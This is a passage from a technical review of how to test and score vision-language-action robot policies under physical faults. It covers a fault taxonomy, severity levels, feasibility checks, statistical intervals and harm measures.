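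Correcting for the wrong parameter can do more harm than the fault itself. *Probing Invisible Actuation Shifts for Test-Time Calibration of Visuomotor Policies* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested Cosmos Policy with commands that took effect one or two control steps late. Without correction, the policy succeeded in 98 and 92 percent of LIBERO-Spatial episodes, respectively. A correction method then made small test movements and estimated only how strongly the arm responded. Because the responses came late, the method could match a backward movement to a forward command and wrongly estimate that the arm moved in reverse. It then inverted the policy's commands, and success fell to zero. A version that also estimated the delay scored 98 and 99 percent.

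### Evidence, onset and feasibility

The two existing schemes for classifying a fault's visibility are similar, and neither has a separate class for changes to proprioception. Cui and colleagues divide LIBERO-RIG's changes into six that the cameras record directly, four that are latent and one, to the gripper pads, that is only weakly observable. Liu, Xie and colleagues classify a change by whether a single frame reveals it. An encoder offset does not change the images, but it gives the policy a false joint angle before the arm has moved. This matters only if the policy uses that reading. A taxonomy should therefore list evidence from the cameras and from proprioception separately.

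For onset and duration, *Residual Fault Adaptation for Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation Under Runtime Joint Faults* (2026) offers a compact notation. The paper studies a robot hand with 16 joints and writes a fault as

f = (𝒥, κ, ξ, t<sub>onset</sub>)

Here 𝒥 is the set of affected joints, κ is the type of fault, ξ holds its parameters, and t<sub>onset</sub> is the step at which it begins. For a temporary lock, ξ includes the number of steps before release. An elbow that locks after 100 steps and releases 40 steps later is written ({elbow}, lock, 40 steps, 100). The paper's simulation freezes the joint's target instead of jamming the joint, so the simulated fault is closer to a command problem than to a seized gear.

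The time of onset can affect success even when the controller knows exactly what has failed. *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (2026) tested this on a thruster-driven robot. A controller with perfect fault information succeeded in 82.4 percent of episodes when several thrusters were weak from the start, and in 75.5 percent when they weakened a quarter of the way through. For a controller that had to infer the fault from recent observations, the success rate fell by 15.2 percentage points, probably because those observations still came mostly from before the fault. These controllers are much simpler than VLA models, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

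A taxonomy entry should record how researchers determined whether a task was still possible. To check this after the robot's base had moved, Cui and colleagues used a scripted controller that followed a human demonstration. It confirmed that tasks were possible in 26 of 40 combinations of distance and direction. The VLA models completed tasks in 13 of the 14 combinations that the controller had not confirmed. An entry should therefore label a task "shown to be possible" or "not shown to be possible", and reserve "impossible" for cases with a geometric or mechanical proof, such as an object beyond the arm's remaining reach.

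Comparisons between methods need to account for whether each method is given information about the fault. When Khoshnazar and colleagues compared CAPABLE with DEFT on the same locked joint, only DEFT was given the condition of each joint, so the two methods were solving different problems.

### Sixteen faults

The first table gives the physical properties of sixteen faults, ordered roughly from the software to the hand. "First evidence" means the earliest sign available to the policy if nothing else reports the fault.

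| Fault | Place | Parameter and unit | Common cause | First evidence | Onset and duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late commands | Computer or network | Delay (ms) | Changed set-up | Movement | Sudden or gradual; often varies |
| Speed cap | Controller | Top speed (mm/s) | Safety limit | Fast movement | Sudden; until lifted |
| Protective stop | Controller | Length of stop (s) | Safety limit | Movement | Sudden; temporary |
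| Altered stiffness | Controller | Torque per unit of error (N·m/rad) | Changed set-up | Movement | Sudden; until retuned |
| Rotated command frame | Calibration | Angle (degrees) | Changed set-up or collision | Movement | Usually sudden; until recalibrated |
| Thermal derating | Motor drive | Maximum torque (N·m) | Safety limit | Movement under load | Minutes or hours; until cool |
| Free-swinging joint | Motor | Torque (zero) | Damage | Movement, as the arm drops | Sudden; until repaired |
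| Extra friction | Gears or bearings | Friction torque (N·m) | Wear | Movement | Gradual; until serviced |
| Backlash | Gears | Gap (degrees) | Wear | Reversal of direction | Gradual; until serviced |
| Locked joint | Bearing or brake | Fixed angle (degrees) | Damage | Movement | Sudden; sometimes temporary |
| Restricted range | Joint or controller | Lowest and highest angle (degrees) | Damage or safety limit | Reaching the limit | Sudden; until repaired or lifted |
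| Bent link | Link | Angle of bend (degrees) | Collision | Camera, if the bend is large | Sudden; until repaired |
| Encoder offset | Joint sensor | Offset (degrees) | Collision or wear | Proprioception | Sudden or gradual; until reset |
| Unexpected load | Hand | Force (N) | Changed set-up | Movement, or camera | Sudden; until removed |
| Weak grip | Finger motor | Gripping force (N) | Wear or damage | Slipping object | Gradual; until repaired |
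| Worn gripper pads | Fingertips | Coefficient of friction; thickness (mm) | Wear | Wrist camera, faintly | Gradual; until replaced |

The second table covers what an operator or test designer needs to know about the same faults. Its last column includes only the studies discussed so far, so a blank entry doesn't mean nobody has run the test.

| Fault | Is the task still possible? | Can the controller report it? | Likely harm if the policy carries on | Test on a VLA or similar model |
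|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late commands | Yes, if objects stay still | Yes, with time stamps | Acts on an old view of the scene | Cui and colleagues; Liu, Xie and colleagues |
| Speed cap | Yes, with enough time | Yes | Gripper closes short of the object | None |
| Protective stop | Yes, if the scene is unchanged | Yes | Resumes an old plan near a person | None |
| Altered stiffness | Usually | Yes | Overshoots and hits objects | Liu, Xie and colleagues |
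| Rotated command frame | Yes, at up to 25 degrees | No | Knocks nearby objects | Cui and colleagues |
| Thermal derating | Depends on load and pose | Yes | Arm sags or drops its load | None; Zhang and colleagues tested a fixed loss of torque |
| Free-swinging joint | Depends on the joint | Often | Arm falls | None |
| Extra friction | Yes, until it exceeds the motor's torque | Only indirectly | Motor overheats | Jo and colleagues; Lee and colleagues; others |
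| Backlash | Usually | No | Small misses | Lee and colleagues |
| Locked joint | Depends on joint and task | Indirectly, from the position error | Motor strains against the lock | Jo and colleagues; Khoshnazar and colleagues |
| Restricted range | Depends on joint and task | Yes, if deliberate | Joint pushes against its limit | Jo and colleagues; Khoshnazar and colleagues |
| Bent link | Usually | No | Misses; a crack may spread | None |
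| Encoder offset | Usually | No | Reaches the wrong place | Random noise only: Cui and colleagues |
| Unexpected load | Until it exceeds the motors' torque | Only indirectly | Hand sinks and hits objects | Lee and colleagues; Liu, Xie and colleagues |
| Weak grip | Depends on the object's weight | Sometimes | Drops the object | Only with other changes: Liu, Xie and colleagues |
| Worn gripper pads | Depends on weight and speed | No | Drops the object | Size only: Cui and colleagues |

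The answers about reporting depend on the arm, since a more expensive one may have sensors that a cheap one lacks.

### Three robots with the same success rate

Suppose the success rates of three robots each fall from 95 to 60 percent of episodes. The first has a worn shoulder joint, the second hit a shelf and bent a link, and the third has a new speed cap. A benchmark that reports only success rates would show equal damage in all three.

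In the first robot, wear has added, say, 5 N·m of friction in the gears. The change developed over months and will stay until someone services the joint. The cameras show nothing unusual before the arm moves, and the motor current rises just as it would with cold grease. The robot can still do the task as long as the motor can overcome the friction, so stronger commands are a reasonable response within the motor's limits. An engineer could also let the arm warm up and test it again. If the robot then succeeds, the grease was cold. Otherwise, the joint probably needs a service, but the robot may be able to work until then on tasks where a failed grasp does no harm.

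For the second robot, the parameter is the angle of the bend. The 2-degree bend in the earlier example displaces the hand by about 14 mm, and a policy that outputs absolute poses would miss by roughly that much. A policy that outputs delta actions would misdirect a 5 cm movement by up to about 2 degrees, or 1.7 mm, and can still find the displaced hand in the camera image. A drop of 35 points would therefore suggest absolute actions or a larger bend. Stronger commands wouldn't help, because the joints already reach the commanded angles. The robot should stop, because a bent link may also be cracked. If the link passes inspection, an engineer can measure the arm's new geometry and enter it in the controller.

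The third robot is undamaged, but its hand's top speed is capped. The parameter is that top speed, and the controller has its exact value. The severity of the cap depends on how fast the policy normally moves the arm. In the OpenVLA-OFT chunk that Cui and colleagues replayed, the hand covered 48 mm in 0.4 seconds, an average of 120 mm/s. A cap of 250 mm/s would probably not have affected that movement, but a cap of 60 mm/s would have halved its length.

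Here, as with J-PARC and a deliberately restricted joint, an automatic correction could work against the safety limit. Lee and colleagues propose a method that measures the gap between each commanded movement and the one the arm made, then trains the policy to make up the difference:

target = command − (executed movement − command)

With the earlier cap of 12.5 mm per command, a command of 20 mm produces a gap of −7.5 mm, so the new target is 27.5 mm. The arm still moves 12.5 mm. If the policy fully learned the new target, the next gap would be −15 mm and the next target 42.5 mm. If someone then removed the cap, the policy would command more than twice the original movement. The actual method learns slowly and penalises large changes to the policy, which would limit this growth, but it cannot distinguish a safety limit from friction.

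A better response is to slow the policy down. *FreeSpeed* (2026) describes how to do this without retraining. When a user asks for a lower speed, the method repeats predicted actions and shrinks the movements in them. A safety controller could send the same request when it imposes a cap. Eight movements of 20 mm would then become about thirteen of at most 12.5 mm. The hand would cover the full 160 mm in 0.65 seconds instead of 0.4, and the gripper would close in the right place. The task would also need a longer time limit. If the failures behind the 60 percent success rate were all time-outs, the policy may have no fault to correct.

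### Which faults still need tests?

RoboStress tests backlash directly. Lee and colleagues model it by keeping each link still until the motor has crossed the gap in the gears, so the error depends on which way the joint last moved. Backlash alone reduced π0's success rate from 91.1 to 68.0 percent. π0.5 scored 83.4 percent when the gap grew steadily during the episode.

RoboStress also tests some combinations of faults. With friction and backlash together in every joint, π0 scored 26.8 percent. If the separate tests used the same severities as the combined one, the two effects roughly multiply. Friction alone left 40 percent of π0's normal successes and backlash alone left 75 percent, which predicts a combined score of 27.5 percent. Adding flexible joints reduced the score to 23.0 percent. These combinations all represent wear, whereas a collision that bends a link and moves a camera would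 combine a body fault with a perceptual shift. Liu, Xie and colleagues come closest to testing this. They changed the arm's response and the scene camera in the same episodes, which reduced Cosmos Policy's score on LIBERO-Spatial from 98 to 42.8 percent.

The main test of a fault that begins during a task is by Lee and colleagues, who apply extra load only while the gripper is holding something. They matched the simulated load to a real arm carrying a bowl with 1 kg of weights, and π0.5 succeeds in 44.1 percent of episodes. A joint that locks halfway through a task is a different problem, because the arm may already be holding the object in a pose from which the working joints can't finish the task. Jo and colleagues released a locked joint during the task but did not lock a healthy one.

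Tests of grasping are weaker. Liu, Xie and colleagues varied the gripper's force limit, but always together with the arm's response and the camera, so the results don't isolate the effect of a weak grip. LIBERO-RIG changed the size of its simulated pads but not their friction. Among correction methods, J-PARC, CAPABLE and Liu, Xie and colleagues' method leave the gripper command unchanged, and the health vector in Arslan and Erkent's model has no entry for the gripper. If the fingers slip, a policy would probably need to squeeze harder, lift more slowly or grasp the object elsewhere, and none of these methods is designed to make those changes.

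Researchers have studied deliberate limits, such as speed caps, much less than damage. The closest evidence on speed comes from *Faster Imitation by Re-timing Demonstrations Within the Controller Limit* (2026), which ran a trained policy at twice its normal speed on one task. The controller could not fully carry out the larger commands, so successful episodes became only 13 percent shorter. The success rate fell by 26 percentage points. A speed cap creates a similar mismatch by lowering the limit instead of increasing the commands. A simulated cap is one of the easiest missing tests to add, since it needs only a maximum distance per control step.

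Thermal derating and protective stops would take slightly more work. A simulated derating could reduce the motor's maximum torque as its recent load rises, so that holding the arm outstretched lowers the limit further. A test of protective stops would need something in the scene to change during the stop, because otherwise the policy could resume an old chunk without any penalty. *VLALagBench* (2026) identifies a related gap for slow networks: earlier benchmarks with moving objects had not varied the delay, the objects' speed and the policy together.

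All the body-fault tests of VLA models described so far use a single arm. With two arms, a fault in one can pull an object out of the other's grip, but the healthy arm might be able to take over the task. On a legged robot, a weak joint can cause a fall before the hands reach anything. Earlier experiments with damaged walking robots used specialised walking controllers, so they don't show whether a VLA model could keep its balance and finish a manipulation task.

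### Can a list of faults ever be complete?

One objection to a taxonomy is that robots will always fail in ways it doesn't list. A cable can snag on a table edge, a screw can work loose, or a software update can swap two settings. A policy that passes tests for sixteen listed faults might still fail on one that isn't listed.

One reply is to define tests by the altered parameter instead of the cause. A snagged cable pulls on the arm much as an unexpected load does, so a test with external forces may cover part of its effect even if nobody thought of cables. Liu, Xie and colleagues' method shows how far this idea can go. It describes each direction of the hand's movement with three numbers:

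movement ≈ k · g · (command δ steps earlier) + β

The constant k is how far a healthy arm moves per unit of command. The gain g is the arm's current response relative to a healthy arm's, δ is the delay in steps, and β is a steady drift. Before each episode, the robot spends 30 steps, or 1.5 seconds at LIBERO's usual rate, making small movements, two forward and two back along each axis. If the arm moves 6 mm where a healthy one moves 4 mm, the gain is 1.5. If each response comes one step late, the delay is 1. The forward and backward movements cancel out, so any net displacement must come from drift. If the hand ends 9 mm low, it has drifted 0.3 mm per step.

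The method corrected for several faults without identifying any of them. On LIBERO-Spatial, Liu, Xie and colleagues used it to raise Cosmos Policy's success rate from 15 to 96 percent when the controller was three times as stiff as normal, and from 9 to 65 percent when a force of 30 N pushed the hand down.

Results from two real arms also favour classifying faults by parameters rather than causes. Lee and colleagues compared a new AgileX Piper arm with one used for a year. The average gap between commanded and actual movement was 32.9 percent on the new arm and 35.0 percent on the old one, and π0.5 succeeded in 43 percent of trials on both. Classifying by wear would have put the two arms in different categories even though they behaved almost identically. Part of the gap is probably normal lag, because a controller rarely completes one command before the next arrives.

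A set of parameters can also be incomplete. The three-number model has no term for a load that appears during the task, or for a push in one direction that moves the hand in another, which a bent link can cause. It can't represent backlash, because the arm's response then depends on the direction it was moving before. The model fits changes in stiffness only approximately, and when the controller was too soft, the correction reduced success on LIBERO-Goal from 79 to 62 percent.

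Testing every combination of parameters isn't practical. Suppose eight numbers describe each joint: its lowest and highest angle, top speed, maximum torque, friction, backlash, stiffness and encoder offset. A seven-joint arm then has 56 parameters, which form 1,540 pairs. With five levels per parameter and 500 episodes per condition, testing every pair on one LIBERO suite would take about 19 million episodes, 22 times as many as all of LIBERO-RIG. Test designers therefore have to choose which combinations to test, and the causes of faults are a good guide to which ones are realistic. For example, wear tends to increase both friction and backlash, while a collision is more likely to bend a link and cause an encoder offset.

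## How should a fault test be run and scored?

A fault test runs the same policy on the same tasks with a healthy body and a faulty one, so that any difference in the results comes from the fault. The comparison works only if the fault affects the body as intended, the arm can still do the task, and there are enough independent episodes to tell a real loss from chance. The score also needs to measure more than success, because two robots that fail equally often can do different amounts of damage.

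### Putting the fault in the body

A simulator should apply a fault where the real one would act. FailBench, by Nguyen and colleagues, changes motor gains, joint limits and mechanical properties while the simulation runs, instead of only adding noise to the control signal. Some faults do act on the commands. A rotated command frame, for example, is an error between the policy and the controller, so a test can simulate it by rotating each command.

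The next step is to confirm that the fault took effect. If the simulator ignores a setting, the test runs a healthy arm labeled as faulty, and the policy looks robust. Cui and colleagues guarded against this when they changed the table's height, which only two of LIBERO's four suites allow. Their code checks the scene at every reset and stops with an error if the change would have no effect. They also confirmed beforehand that noise in the reported hand pose reached the inputs the policies read, which mattered because the noise barely lowered success.

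A simple check for joint faults is to play the same fixed series of commands on the healthy arm and the faulty one, and record how far each joint moves. A joint with added friction should move less than a healthy one. If it doesn't move at all, the fault is effectively a lock. Khoshnazar and colleagues describe an actuator fault partly by the share of a commanded motion that the joint completes. Publishing that share for every test level would make friction, weak motors and locks easier to compare across simulators.

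Software errors can also look like faults. In their first run of X-VLA, Cui and colleagues mistakenly converted its absolute actions to deltas, which reduced its success rates on the four unaltered suites to 26, 1, 57 and 3 percent. They discarded the run. Later, 48 groups of MolmoAct episodes recorded no successes because a connection had dropped. Reproducing a policy's published score on the healthy arm before testing faults catches errors like the first.

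Another useful control is a fault that can't affect the policy. NORA doesn't use the wrist camera, so moving that camera should change nothing. But 30 of 2,000 episodes ended differently from the healthy run. Cui and colleagues did not find the cause, and they don't interpret differences of that size anywhere in the benchmark.

### Building a severity ladder

The first level of a severity ladder should run the injection code with the fault's magnitude set to zero, and the result should match the healthy arm. The next levels should be mild enough that most policies still succeed, so that the test can show where performance begins to fall.

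Jo and colleagues started their friction tests at 150 times the normal level in one joint, but in Zhang and colleagues' simulation, doubling the friction in every joint made most episodes fail. In a set-up like Zhang and colleagues', the most informative levels lie between normal and doubled friction.

Some of those levels can come from measurements. The change in friction between a cold and a warm gearbox would make a good early level, since healthy robots go through it in normal use. The middle levels could come from measurements of worn joints, and the top level could be just below the friction that stops the motor. Each level needs a value in newton metres.

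Such measurements are scarce for small robot arms. Without them, a test designer has to choose the levels by judgement, as Cui and colleagues did, and should say so.

A ladder of fault levels also lets testers report a policy's tolerance in physical units. Cui and colleagues list the harshest level at which each model still succeeds in at least 80 percent of episodes. For a rotated command frame, that is 2 degrees for NORA, 5 for OpenVLA-OFT, 10 for π0.5 and at least 25 for X-VLA. An engineer whose calibration stays within 3 degrees can compare that limit directly with these numbers. However, the cut-off exaggerates small differences. OpenVLA-OFT is listed at 5 degrees because it missed 80 percent at 10 degrees by less than 2 percentage points.

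### Giving every policy the same faults

Drawing faults at random for each policy may give one policy easier episodes than another. Cui and colleagues avoid this with a manifest, a file of 107,000 entries that fixes the size and direction of the fault in every episode before any model runs. Each model starts from the same object positions and gets the same fault in the same episode, such as a 10-degree rotation to the left. A checksum on each file reveals any later change.

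A fault that begins at a fixed step can reach different policies at different stages of the task. If a joint locks at step 100, a fast policy may already be lowering the bowl onto the plate while a slow one is still reaching for it. The manifest could instead tie the fault to an event, such as the moment the gripper first closes, so that both policies would face it at the same stage, though at different times. A thorough test would include both fixed-step and event-based faults, because real faults can begin at any stage.

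### Checking that the task is still possible

We learn little about a policy from a score of zero if no controller could have done the task. Cui and colleagues used three checks for this, and the problems they ran into are as instructive as the results.

One check replays a human demonstration on the faulty arm, with the commands adjusted to cancel the fault. For example, the replay rotates each command back by 10 degrees if the fault rotates it by 10 degrees, or divides it by 1.5 if the fault makes it 50 percent too strong. Replays on the healthy arm succeeded only 70 to 90 percent of the time, depending on the suite, so Cui and colleagues used that rate as the baseline. The adjusted replays reached 93 to 107 percent of the healthy rate. Each rate came from 20 replays, so a single replay moves it by 5 points, and the values above 100 percent are due to chance. The check works only for faults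 that adjusting the commands can undo, so it can't be used for a locked joint.

To check whether tasks were still possible at a wrong control rate, Cui and colleagues first replayed demonstrations with the commands retimed to the new rate. The replays failed so often that they made tasks seem impossible even under mild changes, because a replay without feedback can't correct small errors as they build up. They replaced the replays with a scripted controller that reads the arm's true position at every step, which they also used for a moved base. A condition passed if this controller reached 80 percent of its success rate on the healthy robot.

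The scripted controller was still too weak to confirm that the task was possible in 30 cases across control rate, base position and table height. In some of the mildest table-height cases it succeeded 63 percent of the time, while even the worst VLA model scored 94 to 100 percent. The remaining check was therefore whether any tested model succeeded. In 29 of the 30 cases, at least one model reached 30 percent of its own healthy score, and in the other case four models had 20 successes in total.

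Leaving out the 30 cases raised the average scores of the four models examined by 0.7 to 1.6 points, with larger gains for the less robust models, and reversed the ranking of π0 and π0.5 on table height. Cui and colleagues therefore kept every case in the score and plan to publish the checks alongside it.

The choice has a much larger effect on tests of locked joints. The table shows how π0.5's average success rate, in percent, changes if the score leaves out the shoulder and elbow, as J-PARC's training did.

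| | All seven joints | Without shoulder and elbow |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 with a locked joint | 48.4 | 66.7 |
| π0.5 with J-PARC | 55.2 | 76.2 |
| Share of the lost success that J-PARC recovers | 14 | 32 |

The same experiment can therefore show J-PARC recovering a seventh of the loss or nearly a third, depending on the average used. Neither average is clearly right, because CAPABLE completed some tasks with either joint locked. A report should give the score for each joint, both averages, and any evidence that each task was possible.

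### How many episodes are enough?

With few trials, chance can hide even a large effect. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark for general-purpose robot policies, puts the 95 percent interval at about ±30 points for ten trials with a success rate near 50 percent. With 100 trials, it narrows to about ±10 points. The usual formula for this interval is unreliable near 0 and 100 percent, where *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends the Wilson interval. If a policy fails all 20 of its trials, the Wilson interval for its success rate runs from 0 to about 16 percent.

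These figures assume that the trials are independent, but episodes of the same task are not. If a bowl has an awkward rim, a policy may drop it in most of the task's 50 episodes. Another 50 episodes would give a more precise estimate of performance on that bowl but little information about other tasks.

Results from Cui and colleagues show how much the choice of independent unit affects the confidence interval. At level 3, their eight models succeeded in 76.7 percent of 168,000 episodes. The 95 percent interval runs from 76.5 to 76.9 percent if every episode counts as independent. If the task is the independent unit, the interval runs from 74.2 to 78.9 percent and is about twelve times as wide. About 1,200 independent episodes would give the same precision as this wider interval.

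Cui and colleagues calculated the wider interval with a cluster bootstrap. For each suite, a program draws ten times at random from the ten tasks, so some tasks can appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all the episodes of each drawn task and recalculates the success rate. After 5,000 repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the results form the interval. Ten tasks are few for this method, and they acknowledge that the true uncertainty may differ from the interval.

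What counts as one independent sample depends on the test. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of industrial robot tasks, robots do one job after another without a scene reset. Each job starts from whatever the last one left behind, so the whole run is one sample. The same applies to a real arm whose gearbox warms up over a morning of trials. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, support for a claim about unfamiliar objects depends on the number of objects tested, not the number of trials. By the same reasoning, a claim about worn arms needs several worn arms. Lee and colleagues compared one new arm with one used for a year, which can't support a general claim about wear, however many trials each arm ran.

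### Comparing two policies on the same episodes

When two policies run identical episodes, the evidence about which is better comes from the episodes where only one succeeds. Suppose policies A and B each run the same 40 episodes. Both succeed in 20, both fail in 12, and only A succeeds in the other 8, so A's success rate is 70 percent and B's is 50 percent. If these results are treated as two unrelated samples, equally good policies would show a gap this large by chance about 7 percent of the time. Comparing the policies episode by episode gives stronger evidence, because equally good policies would tend to split those 8 episodes evenly, and all 8 would go to the same policy less than 1 percent of the time.

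*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* estimates that 57 matched pairs are typically enough to detect a 20-point difference, whereas two separate samples would need to be larger. The pairs still have to be independent of one another. If all 8 of A's extra successes came from one task, they would mostly show that A is better at that task.

The result of a paired test depends on how consistent a gap is across comparisons as well as on its size. At level 3, twisting the scene camera lowered average success 19 points more than the wrong control rate did, but Cui and colleagues' paired test found no significant difference between the two. Cosmos Policy did very badly at that control rate, while most other models were barely affected. The test did find a significant difference between errors in command strength and noise in the reported pose, which were only 2.3 points apart, because the difference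 was in the same direction in most comparisons.

Finding no significant difference is not enough to show that a fault does no harm, because a test with five episodes would find none for almost any fault. Showing this requires a non-inferiority test, in which researchers set the largest acceptable loss in advance and check whether the evidence rules out a larger one. Cui and colleagues allowed a loss of 5 percent of the healthy success rate, so the whole 95 percent interval for the ratio of faulty to healthy success had to lie above 0.95.

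| Severity | Success (%) | Ratio to healthy | 95% interval | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 91.4 | 0.981 | 0.978–0.984 | Yes |
| Level 2 | 84.5 | 0.907 | 0.896–0.916 | No |
| Level 3 | 76.7 | 0.823 | 0.808–0.836 | No |
| Level 4 | 59.1 | 0.635 | 0.614–0.654 | No |
| Level 5 | 50.9 | 0.546 | 0.523–0.568 | No |

The intervals are narrow because each one compares healthy and faulty episodes of the same tasks, which cancels most of the differences in difficulty. The 5 percent margin is a convention, and a robot that handles glass might need a smaller one.

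A pass also applies only to the average result. Even a level 1 camera move, the mildest, cut X-VLA's success rate on LIBERO-Object by 60 points. Someone choosing a policy for a particular robot needs test results for the specific policy and fault.

### Measuring harm

Nguyen and colleagues define the impact of a failure at one moment as

impact = Σ P(contact | failure) · S

The impact of a failure at a given moment is the sum of P × S over every pairing of a hazard with something it could damage. The hazards are the robot's body, the object it carries and that object's contents. P is the chance that the failure leads to harmful contact, and S is the severity of that contact. Suppose a robot carries a mug over a table, and S is 2 for a plate and 10 for a person's hand. If a dropped mug has a 20 percent chance of hitting the plate and a 5 percent chance of hitting the hand, the impact is 0.2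 × 2 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.9, with more than half coming from the hand even though it is less likely to be hit.

FailBench estimates P by measuring how much the outline of the carried object overlaps the outline of each object below it when viewed from above. Nguyen and colleagues tested the estimate on four paths for stacking one object on another, with 60 simulated runs per path and a 25 percent chance of a drop in each run.

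| Path | Predicted harm | Observed harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.347 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 0.430 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 0.363 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.236 | 0.27 |

The estimate correctly identified the safest and the most harmful path. But estimated harm was slightly lower for path 1 than for path 3, while observed harm was more than eight times as high on path 1 as on path 3. With about 15 drops per path, a few bad bounces could explain part of this difference. The estimate also relies on overlap seen from above, which can't predict where an object will roll. A fault test in simulation can record contacts directly instead of estimating them. FailBench's simulator outputs their positions and forces.

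The formula assumes a failure has already happened, so it leaves out how often failures occur. To compare two robots, a tester would have to multiply the impact by each robot's failure rate. The severity values are also judgements, so testers should report the raw contact forces alongside any weighted total.

Three measures would be the most useful to report alongside a success rate. The first is the largest contact force in each episode, including successful ones, since an arm can knock over a glass and still deliver the bowl. The second is the share of episodes that end in a safe stop, in which the arm halts without dropping anything or pressing against an object. The third is the share of unnoticed failures, in which the robot continues as if the last step had worked.

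Two policies that both succeed in 60 of 100 episodes can differ greatly in how they fail. If one stops safely in 35 of its failures and the other in only 5, someone has to clean up after 5 of the first policy's episodes and 35 of the second's. Most VLA models cannot signal that they have abandoned a task, so a test of safe stops would have to cover the policy together with whatever monitors it.

### Weighting faults by how often they happen

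An average over faults usually weights each fault equally, but faults rarely occur equally often. The table shows two models' success rates, in percent, under the four latent faults in LIBERO-RIG, averaged over all suites and levels. The weights in the second column are invented for illustration.

| Fault | Invented share of faulty days | π0.5 | X-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated command frame | 60 | 75.1 | 96.8 |
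| Commands too strong or too weak | 25 | 93.2 | 96.8 |
| Noise in the reported hand pose | 10 | 96.8 | 92.7 |
| Wrong control rate | 5 | 84.6 | 55.7 |
| Average with equal weights | | 87.4 | 85.5 |
| Average with the invented weights | | 82.3 | 94.3 |

With the four faults weighted equally, π0.5 is 2 points ahead of X-VLA. With the invented weights, X-VLA is 12 points ahead, because the most common fault is the one it handles best. X-VLA would keep its lead until running at the wrong control rate accounted for about a third of faulty days, assuming the other three faults kept their proportions. A site that often moves policies between controllers might reach that share.

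The scores also treat all five levels as equally common, although small calibration errors are probably far more frequent than 25-degree ones. A weighted average can hide a severe but rare failure. X-VLA fails almost completely at 5 Hz, but this barely changes the average because the fault has a weight of only 5 percent. The worst result should therefore be reported alongside the average.

### Testing on real robots

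Faults on real arms can damage the hardware, which is one reason Jo and colleagues locked only two joints of their WidowX. Testers can reduce the risk by holding a joint still in software, limiting the arm's speed and using soft objects, but each precaution makes the test less like the real fault.

These limits keep the number of trials small, and several of the real-arm tests described earlier ran only ten per condition. With so few trials, chance could easily produce a gap like CAPABLE's seven successes against four with the upper arm locked.

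Sequential tests can make better use of scarce trials because the tester checks the evidence as results come in and stops once it is strong enough. The test must be designed for repeated checks, which raise the chance of a false finding in an ordinary test. In *Beyond Binary Success*, Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) report that their sequential test needed up to 70 percent fewer trials than a test of fixed size. It also distinguished between policies sooner when trials were scored on progress through the task instead of only success or failure. Running fewer trials also reduces wear on a faulty arm.

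If all the healthy trials run in the morning and all the faulty ones in the afternoon, the tester can't separate the fault's effect from that of a warmer gearbox. Alternating healthy and faulty trials avoids this when the tester can switch the fault on and off, as with a joint held still by software. Gear wear can't be switched off, so a fair comparison needs several arms.

Cheap arms also provide evidence because their bodies are imperfect. Yu and Qiu (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, tested four policies on a low-cost arm they describe as having backlash, control delay, jittery motion and imperfect calibration. They trained each policy on 100 demonstrations per task from the same arm, then tested it in 20 trials per task, for a total of 320 trials across all policies. The table gives success rates in percent. ACT is an imitation-learning policy without language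 pretraining, and the others are VLA models.

| Policy | Move a pen | Sort by colour | Pack snacks | Put a pen in a holder | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 95 | 10 | 55 | 65 | 56 |
| Wall-X | 95 | 0 | 30 | 80 | 51 |
| ACT | 75 | 0 | 10 | 50 | 34 |
| SmolVLA | 70 | 5 | 10 | 45 | 33 |

Yu and Qiu also recorded "state mismatch", in which the policy continues from a false assumption, for example by carrying an object it failed to pick up. State mismatch, which is similar to the unnoticed failure proposed above, occurred in 46 percent of π0.5's failed trials and 98 percent of ACT's. When something went wrong partway through, π0.5 recovered in 8 of 26 cases and SmolVLA in 1 of 31. Measures like these show differences that success rates don't show, and they require only an observer with clear definitions.

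Failure causes need careful definitions. Yu and Qiu write that each failed trial has one primary cause, but the percentages for ACT's four causes add up to 300. The figures must include every problem that occurred, so they can't show which one caused the most failures.

The study also can't show how much the arm's flaws contributed. Yu and Qiu injected no faults, did not measure the backlash or delay, and had no better arm for comparison. With the same hardware, all four policies did well at moving a pen and badly at sorting by colour, so the task clearly mattered a lot. Measuring each joint's backlash and repeating the trials on a more precise arm would turn this into a fault test.

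### What a fault report should state

- The physical parameter changed, its value in physical units at each level, and whether that value comes from measurements or judgement.
- Where the simulator or robot applies the fault, and the recorded motion that confirms it took effect.
- When the fault starts and ends, and whether every policy faced the same faults and starting positions.
- What the policy and any correction method know about the fault.
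- The evidence that each task was still possible, with scores both with and without the doubtful cases.
- The healthy success rate, and results for each joint, fault and level as well as the average.
- The number of tasks, episodes, arms and training runs, and which of them the intervals treat as independent.
- Contact forces, safe stops and unnoticed failures.
- Any weights used in an average, their source, and the worst single result.
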